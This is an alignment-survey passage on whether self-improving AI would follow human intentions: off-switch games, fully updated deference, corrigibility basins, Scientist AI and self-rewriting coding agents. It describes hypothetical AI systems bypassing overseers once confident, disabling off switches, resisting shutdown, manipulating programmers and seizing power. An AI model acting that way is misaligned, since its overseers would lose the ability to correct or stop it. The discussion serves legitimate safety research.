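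Bensinger compared three routes to an AI that gives people what they want:

1. Solve the problem of meaning in general, build an AI that follows the real meaning of instructions, and tell it to satisfy our preferences.
2. Solve the problem of preference in general, and program the AI directly to work out what people prefer and satisfy that.
3. Work out our particular preferences ourselves and write them in.

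He thought Loosemore's argument relied on getting the AI to understand what people mean, and he doubted that this was easier than working out what they want. A seed AI might not be advanced enough to understand an instruction to start learning what people mean. Meaning might also be thousands of separate problems, if brains encode different kinds of content in different ways. Language might even be messier than values. And a system may need to know a lot about what somebody wants before it can work out what they mean, in which case solving meaning includes solving preference.

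Understanding an instruction also doesn't settle how to carry it out. A program could work out which drug the nurse wants for bed nine, then get it by taking the last dose from bed ten. Bensinger added that anyone who found code that made an AI care about its programmers' true intentions would have solved the problem of making AI safe, not avoided it.

Bensinger's objections about understanding are weaker now. Language models can interpret most everyday requests, and their developers didn't have to solve the general problem of meaning to build them. A team can now start with a system that already understands a great deal. A later commenter pointed out that Bensinger's argument also assumes a utility function written by hand, which language models don't have. But a developer still has to get a trained system to act on its interpretation of a request, because understanding what people want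 doesn't by itself make the system want to do it.

### Feedback from reality

Bensinger gave three reasons to expect general AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Far more people were working on general AI than on safety. Intelligence helps with almost any goal, while friendliness to humans helps with very few. He also thought intelligence was easier to approach gradually than friendliness. A system slightly better than people at improving AI could improve its own flawed design, but he thought a half-good system that edited its own morality would be at least as likely to get worse as better.

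Suppose each edit has an equal chance of raising or lowering a score by 10 points. A system that can measure the score keeps the good edits and discards the bad ones, so it gains 5 points per edit on average. A system that can't measure the score keeps edits blindly, so its average gain is zero. Bensinger thought programming skill was like the first case and ethics like the second.

The staff do provide some feedback about values, though, since they complain when the program gets things wrong. One commenter asked whether an AI that cared approximately about its users' intentions, and didn't improve too fast, could help people find better ways to control AI. Bensinger had called friendliness an all-or-nothing target, which mostly rules this out. His assumption seems too strong while people can still correct the system, but it is more plausible once they can't, because nobody could then reverse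 its mistakes.

A system that people can still correct may be behaving well only to earn their approval. Another commenter pointed out that such a machine would have a reason to claim that its training had made it moral. Bensinger expected the market to favour software that appears to care what people mean, and expected that most of it wouldn't really care.

### When an autocorrection is a mistake

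In answering Kruel about autocorrect, Bensinger distinguished beliefs, which facts can show to be wrong, from behaviour, which is wrong only by some norm. A machine whose terminal goal was to reproduce the output of present-day autocorrect would never improve on that output, however silly it looked to us, because any improvement would defeat its goal.

Suppose a nurse types "move him to bwd 4", meaning bed 4, and the program changes it to "bad 4". Whether the program has made a mistake by its own standard depends on how it scores corrections. If it should choose the most common word that differs by one letter, and "bad" is more common than "bed", it has succeeded. If it scores a correction by whether the typist leaves it alone, it has also succeeded, provided the nurse didn't notice the change. It has failed only if the standard is the word she meant, and only then does it have a reason of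 its own to change, even though it could know that she meant "bed" in all three cases.

Another commenter imagined a program that calculates the path of a tennis ball to move a racket. The programmer accidentally tells it not to hit the ball, and it dodges the ball every time. The programmer has a false belief about what the program will do, but the program has none about the ball.

The reply was that a conventional program isn't a self-improving AI. The difference matters if the stray instruction to avoid the ball conflicts with the program's goal. A program whose goal is to win points, and which can read its own code, would find the instruction and delete it. But if its goal is to avoid the ball, reading its code would only help it avoid the ball better. Self-improvement can fix faults in how a system pursues its goal and still leave a faulty goal in place.

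### Three readings of "getting things right"

Whether the 2013 commenter's goal of "getting things right in general" would include human intentions depends on what "right" means.

Getting things right could mean having true beliefs. A program with this goal has some reason to learn what the nurse intends, but it doesn't have time to learn everything and might study the hospital's plumbing instead. Even if it learns which drug she wants, it has a reason to deliver the drug only if it also wants people to get what it believes they want.

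"Getting things right" could also mean succeeding by a given standard. If the standard is shorter waiting times, the program will respect the nurse's intentions when misunderstandings cause delays. But if she orders a treatment that takes all afternoon, it has a reason to interpret her order some other way. The program will reliably follow her intentions only if the standard measures whether it does, or if it depends on people who can tell when it doesn't. The program may stop depending on those people as it becomes more capable.

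The most ambitious reading is that the program should have the right standard. Then it might notice that waiting times are a poor measure of a hospital and choose a better one. This also assumes that there is a fact about which standard is right, that the program can discover it, and that the discovery will change what the program does. Bensinger denied that a true belief about the physical world could make a machine more virtuous unless the machine already had some seed of virtue. Even if he was wrong, the right standard might not be human intentions, and a program that discovered the truth about ethics might conclude that it should overrule the nurse.

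The programmer could avoid this by defining "right" as "what the staff intend". The goal would then include human intentions only because she put them there. The commenter's suggestion can work as a design, but it doesn't show that a general concern for correctness leads to obedience.

### Curiosity as a goal

Elon Musk proposed something close to a pure concern for truth when he founded the AI company xAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes him as wanting a "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" AI. Musk thought that such an AI would favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

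Alexander liked the ideal but observed that scientists are curious about fruit flies and usually harm them. A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Or it might dissect a few thousand people, learn the general principles and run simulations from then on. Even if it began by studying human happiness, it would eventually learn enough and want to study something else.

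He also doubted that anyone could train an AI to be curious in the intended way. If developers reward it for exploring the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune, it might learn to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It could satisfy that goal by destroying the solar system, which would leave nothing to be wrong about. Or it might judge how interesting things are by their complexity and prefer random noise to people.

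The post *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes valuing truth because it helps with predictions from valuing it for its own sake, as a child who loves dinosaurs does. If the hospital program values truth as a means to good care, it has no reason to keep studying patients once knowing more would no longer help them, but if it values truth for its own sake, it may have reason to prolong a rare disease in order to study it.

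Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, return to Musk's plan in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recount that xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, and that Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler". They argue that training an AI to seek truth doesn't make it care about truth, and that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy and free people aren't an efficient way of producing truths. Grok's behaviour supports the claim about training, but it is little evidence of how a machine that valued truth would act, because Grok evidently didn't value it.

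### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that gives accurate answers without caring about anything, including the truth. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues argued that such a system could understand agents, even deceptive ones, without being an agent. People could use it to speed up research or to check actions proposed by less trustworthy AIs.

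Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and available actions. They want a system with a great deal of intelligence and very little of the other two. It would not run experiments or desire any understanding beyond what it could deduce from past data. It would therefore have no reason to put anyone in a control group, which removes Alexander's main worry.

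Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. In July 2026 it announced a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The paper itself, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is about the Predictor, the component that estimates probabilities.

The training data would separate facts from claims. If a nurse says that the patient in bed four needs the usual, the data would record only that she said so on Tuesday morning. The Predictor would estimate from all the evidence whether the patient does need it. Without this separation, it might learn to repeat what people say, or to imitate their purposes in saying it.

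Training would also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with training assistants to please people, which LawZero says teaches them to care about the effects of their answers and leads to flattery and unintended goals. So LawZero sees danger in training that others might use to make an AI respect human wishes.

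The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Before training, some small share of possible Predictors would be dangerous. R is the largest that share gets in any group of Predictors with about the same training error, and C is the most that training can multiply it by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require coordinated misjudgements over many questions, and that C is small because training doesn't reward such coordination. How reassuring the theorem is depends on how sound those two arguments are.

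In use, a guardrail would withhold an answer if giving it raised the log-odds of harm too far above the level expected from staying silent. Suppose the probability of harm is 1% if the system stays silent and 2% if it answers. The odds rise from 1/99 to 2/98, so the log-odds rise by

ln(2/98) − ln(1/99) ≈ 0.70

A threshold of 0.5 would block the answer and a threshold of 1 would allow it. The Predictor supplies the probabilities, but people decide which harms to ask about and where to set the threshold.

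Sometimes accuracy doesn't determine what to predict. Suppose a forecast of a drug shortage would lead wards to hoard the drug and cause the shortage, while a forecast of no shortage would also come true. A system whose only goal was accuracy would have no reason to prefer the harmless forecast. In this design, ordinary code outside the Predictor chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. This requires the Predictor to predict accurately what would happen after each forecast, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

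Even a perfect Predictor might assign a 97% probability to the nurse having meant bed nine, and nothing would happen until somebody wrote code to deliver the drug. Its predictions also wouldn't determine which standard the programmer should use. Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that it would find the moral truth, if there is one, because a moral claim enters the data only as something that somebody said.

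The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. Leaving out agents matters because Bengio now believes that the same Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Bengio. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system in which other, partly independent checks supplement its assessments. LawZero is still building and testing the components.

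### Whether a goal can be mistaken

Loosemore attributed the dopamine drip to a Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A reader commenting on his 2015 repost suggested that the real issue was whether an AI could think its goal was mistaken. An AI can doubt its reasoning and still have no way to conclude that its goal is wrong.

Loosemore replied to such objections by imagining an AI in a kitchen that plans to use a flamethrower on some strawberries. It goes ahead even though everyone protests and it knows that the plan comes from bad programming. Loosemore didn't think a workable AI would do this. It could at least go into a safe mode, or point out the fault and suggest a repair. But to do either, it would need to treat its programmers' disapproval as a reason to stop.

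Another reader objected that whether goals are fixed depends on the design. The first reader answered that all programs execute their code, and that if an AI can change its mind about what to value, it really values the process that changes its mind. The other reader thought this stretched the word "value" too far, because nobody says that a paperclip machine wanted to crash all along if its code makes it crash.

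Both had a point. Something in the program has to determine how its goals change, but that could be a procedure, such as asking the staff every Monday what to improve. The procedure could correct many bad goals, but not its own flaws. If the program asks only the managers, for example, it may never learn that it should have asked the patients.

Loosemore suggested making friendliness an instrumental goal, since agents already revise instrumental goals that stop working. The terminal goal could be a long, deliberately vague statement against going to extremes. The other reader remarked that this was close to "do it right". The proposal has the same difficulty, because an AI can tell that an instrumental goal has stopped working only if its terminal goal determines what counts as working. Loosemore preferred to give no goal special status and to rely on many constraints.

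In the 2013 thread, a commenter accused MIRI of assuming that designers should settle an AI's goal at the outset. The usual reason for doing so is that they can't prove a program correct without knowing what it is supposed to do. But if they want to correct the AI later, its goal has to be able to change. Alexander made a similar point about Musk's plan. If Musk builds an AI that follows his orders, he can tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop when it starts vivisecting people, but he can't do that if he makes curiosity its goal.

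Bensinger answered that any desire to rewrite a utility function must come from the function itself, and people who might get the rest of it wrong might get that part wrong too. This is a good reason not to expect flexibility to solve everything, but it isn't a reason to prefer a fixed goal. An imperfect correction procedure can still be useful if it works on the mistakes people actually make. It also creates a new risk, because anyone who can imitate the staff can change the program's goal.

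### Why beliefs and preferences differ

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more recent version of the argument in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, also from the book's supplement. They imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If it keeps mispredicting biology experiments, it has a reason to improve its methods, because better predictions help with almost any goal, including baking giant cheesecakes. But when it examines its preference for giant cheesecakes, it finds that having the preference leads to more of them, so by its own standard nothing is wrong with the preference.

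They compare this with how people respond to evolution. Natural selection built us to spread our genes, and we know this, but most of us would rather raise a few children than spend our lives in donor clinics. We judge what selection "designed" us for by the preferences we already have. They expect an AI to judge its makers' intentions the same way.

The supplement discusses how people sometimes change what seem to be their final values. Someone may not care about slavery at first and later decide that it matters, or may grow fond of a drive they once took only to buy groceries. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's values might change in equally messy ways, but they see no reason for the changes to lead towards what humans want. Their argument therefore depends less on a fixed utility function than Bensinger's did. The outcome is also harder to be sure of, because a process they can't predict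 could either preserve or destroy concern for people.

The argument from self-endorsement also applies to an AI that started out wanting to do what its makers meant. It would have as much reason to keep that preference as the other AI has to keep baking. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that small beginnings of human values would survive. They suggest, for example, that an AI might replace a curious impulse with explicit calculations of what is worth learning. That is plausible for curiosity, because explicit reasoning could largely replace it as a means of finding things out. It is less clear that an AI that cared about people for their own sake would find a substitute for them.

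They also point out that decision theory can easily allow an agent to be uncertain about its own utilities. Someone who believes they love orange juice may try several brands, dislike most of them and conclude they were wrong about what they valued. An AI could likewise treat its goal as an estimate. The programmer would then have to specify what counts as evidence about the goal. In assistance games, one formal version of this idea, the evidence is what people do.

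## Goals that name human intentions as the standard of correctness

"Get things right" covers human intentions only if somebody makes them the standard. The hospital programmer could do this by writing a goal that refers to whatever the staff intend and leaving the program to find out what that is. This middle position combines Bensinger's point that understanding people doesn't make a machine care about them with Loosemore and Kruel's hope that a machine good at understanding people could use that ability to fix its makers' mistakes. One of Bensinger's three routes is to give an AI this kind of goal by programming it to work out what people prefer and satisfy it.

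The programmer still has to decide what the goal refers to, because what a nurse says, what she wants and what she would want if she knew more can all differ. The programmer also has to decide what the program should treat as evidence. Because the program will rewrite itself, the goal must still refer to the same thing after a hundred rewrites.

### Pointing at a goal instead of describing it

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explains why she might not want to write out the staff's intentions herself. It imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building tells the device to get her as far from the building's centre as possible. The gas main explodes and throws the mother's body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.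 The user could keep adding exceptions indefinitely, because they also care about their mother's health, her state of mind and, to a lesser extent, the family dog.

The essay concludes that a wish is safe only with a genie that shares all of the wisher's standards, in which case the wisher can simply ask it to do what they should wish for. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed similar goals under the heading "do what I mean", including the goal of doing whatever we would have had most reason to ask the AI to do. Such a goal can fit in one sentence because the detail stays in people's heads, where the AI has to look for it. But someone still has to build the AI to interpret that sentence charitably.

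In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky objected to reading the essay as a prediction that AI wouldn't understand human values. He said it was about how much an AI's goal has to contain. A goal that refers to human values without describing them can contain much less, as long as it refers to the right thing.

### Statements as evidence

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed an early design for such a goal. It started from goal preservation. An AI with fixed terminal goals won't let its programmers delete one, but it will readily drop an instrumental goal that no longer serves its purpose.

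Yudkowsky wanted terminal goals to be just as easy to revise. The AI would treat its current description of its goal as a hypothesis about something outside itself, which he called Friendliness, and would treat what the programmers said as evidence about it.

In his worked example, the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that a plan is Friendly. If it is, the programmers will say so 80% of the time and will almost never say the opposite. If it isn't, they will object 90% of the time and approve by mistake 1% of the time. The probability that the plan is Friendly after they approve is

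(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 99.9%

It falls to about 0.1% if they object and rises to about 95% if they are silent, because they are more likely to speak up about a bad plan than a good one.

An AI whose goal was to hear approval could threaten the programmers or type the approval in on its own. It would have no reason to do either if it wanted approval as evidence of what the programmers intend, just as someone who wants to know whether a room is warm has no reason to hold a match under the thermometer.

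Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with four versions of a conversation in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The version with a fixed goal refuses correction because correction would mean fewer copies. When a patch makes the programmer's satisfaction the goal, the AI decides to rewire his brain. When the goal refers to what a sane programmer wants, the AI accepts the correction, but only after it has transformed the Midwest. Only the last version checks with him before it starts, since a ten-second delay does far less harm than a mistake of that size. So even an AI whose goal refers to the right thing needs to ask before it does something it can't undo.

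He also warned that it isn't enough to attach numbers to goals and call them probabilities. If pressing a "well done" button automatically raised a goal's number, then whatever got the button pressed would be correct by definition, and the system would effectively have a fixed goal again.

The wording of the goal matters most once the AI can edit itself. If the hospital program's goal is to achieve whatever is in a file called "staff intentions", it could put something easier in the file. If its goal is the list the file contains today, it will leave the file alone, but it will also stop the programmer from correcting it. If its goal is what the staff actually intend, and the file is only its best estimate of that, it has no reason to falsify the file and a good reason to accept corrections.

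Yudkowsky wanted the AI to see its own code in the same way, as the result of what its programmers were trying to do. The AI could then treat a typing error in the goal as interference with their intention and repair it. Programmers could also mark an instruction as important without being sure why. If their stated argument for it turned out to be bad, the AI would look for a better one before dropping the instruction.

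Yudkowsky acknowledged that this is circular. A young AI believes its programmers' statements are reliable because the programmers told it so. This does no harm if the programmers are reliable. But if the AI finds independent evidence that they aren't, further assurances from them can't settle the matter, because untrustworthy programmers would say the same thing.

### What people would want if they knew more

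Someone can say exactly what they intend and still be mistaken about what would help. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but Yudkowsky would say that his "volition" is for box B, since he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

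He proposed that the first superintelligence should act on humanity's collective volition, meaning what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had matured further together. It would act where these improved wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement wouldn't be a simple majority vote.

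The AI would have to predict these wishes from what it knew about people, perhaps including complete readouts of their brains. The prediction might be close to random, people's wishes might contradict each other, or people might not understand the result. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to heed a predicted "don't do that" more readily than a predicted "do this". He also thought a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down if the prediction was too uncertain.

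Yudkowsky intended this process only as a starting point, since one of its tasks would be to determine what process people would prefer and replace itself with that one. In a mailing-list message, he explained that the volition would be the same function that made decisions about the AI's own code, not something external that an independent AI tried to satisfy.

The programmers therefore wouldn't have to get every detail right, but a bad starting definition could still cause permanent errors. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final definitions, each correct by its own standard. He also pointed out that a programmer could give the name "volition-extrapolating" to a process that does no such thing, such as one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

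The further the AI extrapolates, the harder it is for people to check the result. Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend should go only as far as the friend would readily agree, and should accept the friend's decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. He didn't apply the same limit to a superintelligence. A hospital program that orders drugs would have a lot of authority if it could overrule a nurse on behalf of a hypothetical, wiser version of her. Yudkowsky wasn't sure the idea would work, and wrote that he might scrap it entirely within a year.

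### Assistance games and the off switch

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a narrower version of the idea a mathematical form, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. Both start with the same probabilities for its possible values, and each sees what the other does. The robot therefore has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, although neither is an explicit goal.

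These games are hard to solve because the computation grows exponentially with the number of things the human might want. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that reduces the computation by an exponential factor. In the larger games they could then solve, the human's best strategy included actions that taught the robot, and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

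*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same approach to work out when a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot can carry out a plan without asking, drop the plan, or propose it and let the person decide. Its goal is the best result for the person, but it is uncertain how good the plan is.

Suppose the hospital program plans to move a dozen patients to free some beds. It estimates a 60% chance that the move is worth +10 to the staff and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because the new ward lacks necessary equipment.

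| What the program does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the patients without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Drops the plan | 0 | 0 |
| Asks a nurse who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Asks a nurse who errs a fifth of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 | 3.2 |

A nurse who never errs blocks the plan only when it is bad, so the program loses nothing by asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds however confident the program is, and that asking is strictly better whenever the program is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The result depends on the program treating her decision as evidence about the plan. If it expected her to decide at random, asking her could never be better than its own best choice.

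For a person who sometimes errs, they derived a formula for how much the robot gains by asking, assuming that its beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the value the robot expects from the plan, and σ² is the variance, which measures the robot's uncertainty. E[π′] is roughly how much more likely the person is to allow the plan as its value increases. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when Δ is positive, which is more likely when it is uncertain and the person's decisions depend closely on how good the plan is. It is less likely when the robot expects to lose a lot by being overruled. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

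Designers can't just make the program as uncertain as possible, because a program with no information about what the staff want can't identify which plans are worth proposing. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

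### Behaviour doesn't determine preferences

In the off-switch game, the robot knows how often the person errs. A real system would have to learn this, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't do so from the person's behaviour alone.

Behaviour depends both on what people want and on how they try to get it. Say a nurse sometimes skips an allergy check when she is tired. The natural explanation is that she wants her patients to be safe but makes mistakes when tired. She would behave the same way if she wanted to check allergies only when rested and never made a mistake, or if she wanted to harm her patients and was consistently bad at it. All three explanations predict everything she does, so watching her for longer wouldn't help the program choose between them.

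When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work for inferring what people want from their behaviour, because some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. For instance, "she wants to do exactly what she does" needs no account of human error. The program therefore needs an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and it can't get that assumption from the behaviour.

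People understand each other because they share such assumptions. We assume, for example, that a nurse who winces after giving the wrong drug didn't mean to give it. The programmer could write some of these assumptions into the program, or train it on human writing, which is full of remarks about mistakes and regrets. That might work well in practice, but part of the standard would then come from the programmer's choices about code or training data, and the program could be confidently wrong if those choices were bad. Asking the nurse what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour and the program has to assume something about when people's answers are accurate. Malik and colleagues' method doesn't require a perfectly rational human, but its user still has to supply a model of how the human chooses.

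The program's assumption about how often people err also determines whether it defers to them. In the ward example, asking the nurse is better than dropping the plan only if she errs less than 3/7 of the time (about 43%). If the program raises its probability that the move is good to 95%, it will ask only if it estimates that she errs less than about 10% of the time. A program that overestimates human error will bypass people too soon, and it may treat their objections as more errors.

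### When the system has learned enough

Even a program with an accurate model of human error may stop deferring once people have nothing more to teach it. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent unable to learn more about its reward can ignore its uncertainty and maximise its average over the possibilities. It then behaves as if it had a fixed goal, even though it isn't certain what people want.

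Suppose the program is now 95% confident in the ward move, and the nurse is still wrong a fifth of the time. Acting without asking is now worth 8.5 and asking is worth 7.4, so the program has a reason to bypass her. This holds whenever its confidence is above 8/9, or about 89%.

The program may not need to learn from her. If it could determine from the hospital's records, with 95% accuracy, whether the move was good, relying on them would be worth 5.3 in the original example, compared with 3.2 for asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

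A program that infers the staff's intentions more accurately than a tired nurse can express them will serve the staff better by acting, but people need an off switch mainly for cases in which the program is wrong and doesn't detect the error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the value of the plan as a random draw made before the game begins, which makes one source of such errors easier to see. If the program's set of possible draws leaves out what the staff want, the program can learn from everything they do and still become confident in a wrong answer.

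A better reply is that people's intentions can include how they want to be obeyed. The staff may want the program to stop when they tell it to, even if it is sure they are making a mistake. If so, a program that has learned their intentions completely will still stop, provided it gives that wish enough weight against everything else it thinks they want. The programmer could make stopping a separate rule, but then that part of the goal would depend on her wording rather than on what the program learns.

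### Whether a nearly right goal corrects itself

A self-improving system might not need a perfect goal if it would help repair a slightly wrong one. In a 2017 post on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that there is a broad "basin of attraction" around acceptable goals. An AI that roughly wants what its overseers want will know that they would like any remaining errors fixed, so it will tell them about problems and help correct them. Each version will then be closer to what they meant.

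A simple model shows how this could succeed or fail. Let x be how far the goal is from what people intend, as a percentage, and suppose that each round of revision changes it to x²/20. A goal that starts 10% off goes to 5%, then 1.25%, then less than 0.1%. A goal that starts 24% off goes to 28.8% and then to about 41%, because the system's errors spoil its attempts to correct them. The edge of the basin is at 20%, and a goal that starts beyond it gets worse with each revision. For a real system, nobody knows where the edge is, or even how to measure how far the goal is from what people intend.

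*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* lists what such a process would need. The AI has to be willing to change whatever it uses to rank outcomes, and it can't use its present ranking to decide whether to change, because the change will always score worse under that ranking. The revisions have to aim at what people want, so the AI must already care about that to some extent. They also have to make progress overall without ever taking the AI outside the basin. The post describes this process as a difficult research project, so the AI must also be capable enough to contribute to it.

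The post claims that the following argument could persuade a sufficiently capable AI to take part. Evolved creatures get their purposes from evolution and made objects get theirs from their makers, so an AI should conclude that its purpose is what its makers intended or should have intended. But an AI could accept this as a fact about its origins and not be motivated by it, just as most people aren't motivated by what natural selection "designed" them to do. The post acknowledges that an AI with no interest in what people want is outside the basin. The argument therefore works best on an AI that already wants to serve its makers but is unsure how.

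Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. If the hospital program misunderstands what nurses mean by "urgent", its goal gives it a reason to find out. But if its goal refers to the intentions of the wrong people, such as whoever owns the hospital, learning more will only make it better at serving them. The claim of a basin is therefore most convincing when the goal refers to the right people and the program is wrong only about what they want.

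### Following instructions

The hospital program could also aim to do what the staff mean by their instructions, and check with them when it isn't sure. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues for this target, which it calls "do what I mean and check". The program would have to learn what people mean by their words, but not everything they value.

The post compares such a system to a good employee, who asks before clearing the boss's calendar, even when certain that the boss needs a holiday. The employee also doesn't spend a whole budget on one plan that the boss might want to change. Similarly, the program could notice that a nurse was exhausted and offer to find cover, but it wouldn't take her off the rota without permission.

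This makes fully updated deference less of a problem, since an instruction to stop still counts even if the system thinks it knows better. The post also predicts a basin of attraction, mainly because people can question the system, shut it down and rebuild it as it develops. They can then correct mistakes that the system doesn't recognise, but only if it improves slowly enough for them to keep up.

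The target has its own dangers. A system that took it to an extreme might kill the person who gave the first instruction to prevent any interruption, or seize power so it could carry out any later command. If its goal includes future instructions, it also has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it couldn't follow them while it was off. The post suggests dealing with these problems through careful questions and standing instructions while the system is still weak. Even if that works, the system will be only as good as the people instructing it, and the post raises the concern that they might fight over who controls it.

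Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, combines several of these ideas. It describes the values and behaviour that training is meant to produce. Claude is meant to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to consider the goals behind them. Anthropic expects that parts of the constitution will look mistaken in retrospect, plans to revise it, and wants to know if Claude disagrees with it after reflection. Where the text is unclear, Claude should use the reading that makes the document most coherent, taking into account Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions. The text therefore serves partly as evidence of what Anthropic meant, much as programmers' statements did in Yudkowsky's 2001 design.

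The constitution gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development, because training may have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing, including Claude. Claude may object openly or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't resist correction through deception or sabotage. Anthropic wants this priority to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgment. This directly answers the problem of fully updated deference, because the reason to accept correction no longer disappears as the system becomes more certain. But this part of the goal then works more like a fixed rule than something left to interpretation, so Anthropic has to word it well and instil it successfully, or find out in time that it hasn't.

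## What trained and self-improving systems show

Researchers can't read a trained model's terminal goal directly, and its behaviour is usually consistent with more than one goal. But when people build a self-improving system around such a model, they write the program that decides which changes to keep, so anyone can read what that program rewards.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the demand for proof in Schmidhuber's design and tested each rewrite instead. They started with a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model never changed, and the agent could rewrite only the code around it, such as the tools and the steps for solving a problem.

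An outer program keeps an archive of every working agent. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines its test logs and proposes a new feature. It then receives that proposal as a task and writes the feature into its code, which produces a new agent. The outer program tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive because a later improvement may build on them.

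After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems it was tested on from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in Python projects. The original agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one. These changes also helped when the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wasn't used in the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

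The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Models have since saturated SWE-bench, according to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses AI to develop AI. A comparison within the experiment matters more here. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent do all the rewriting, without the benefit of earlier improvements, progress soon tapered off. The full system kept progressing for longer, which suggests that its changes made it better at improving itself.

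The outer program supplied the aim of improvement. It prompted a parent agent to propose a new feature, and the new agent's score depended on coding problems. The design doesn't require the agent to value self-improvement for its own sake. However, the experiment doesn't confirm Omohundro's prediction that self-improvement follows from almost any goal, because nobody gave the agent a different job to see whether it would start editing itself. A test would give a system an ordinary task, access to its own code and enough time to benefit from an upgrade, without mentioning improvement.

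Kruel could also point out that people had to choose the benchmarks, write the instructions and design the archive, and that the agents couldn't change how the outer program chose parents. Zhang and colleagues left that ability for later work, partly because letting the system revise its own search could take far more computing power.

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

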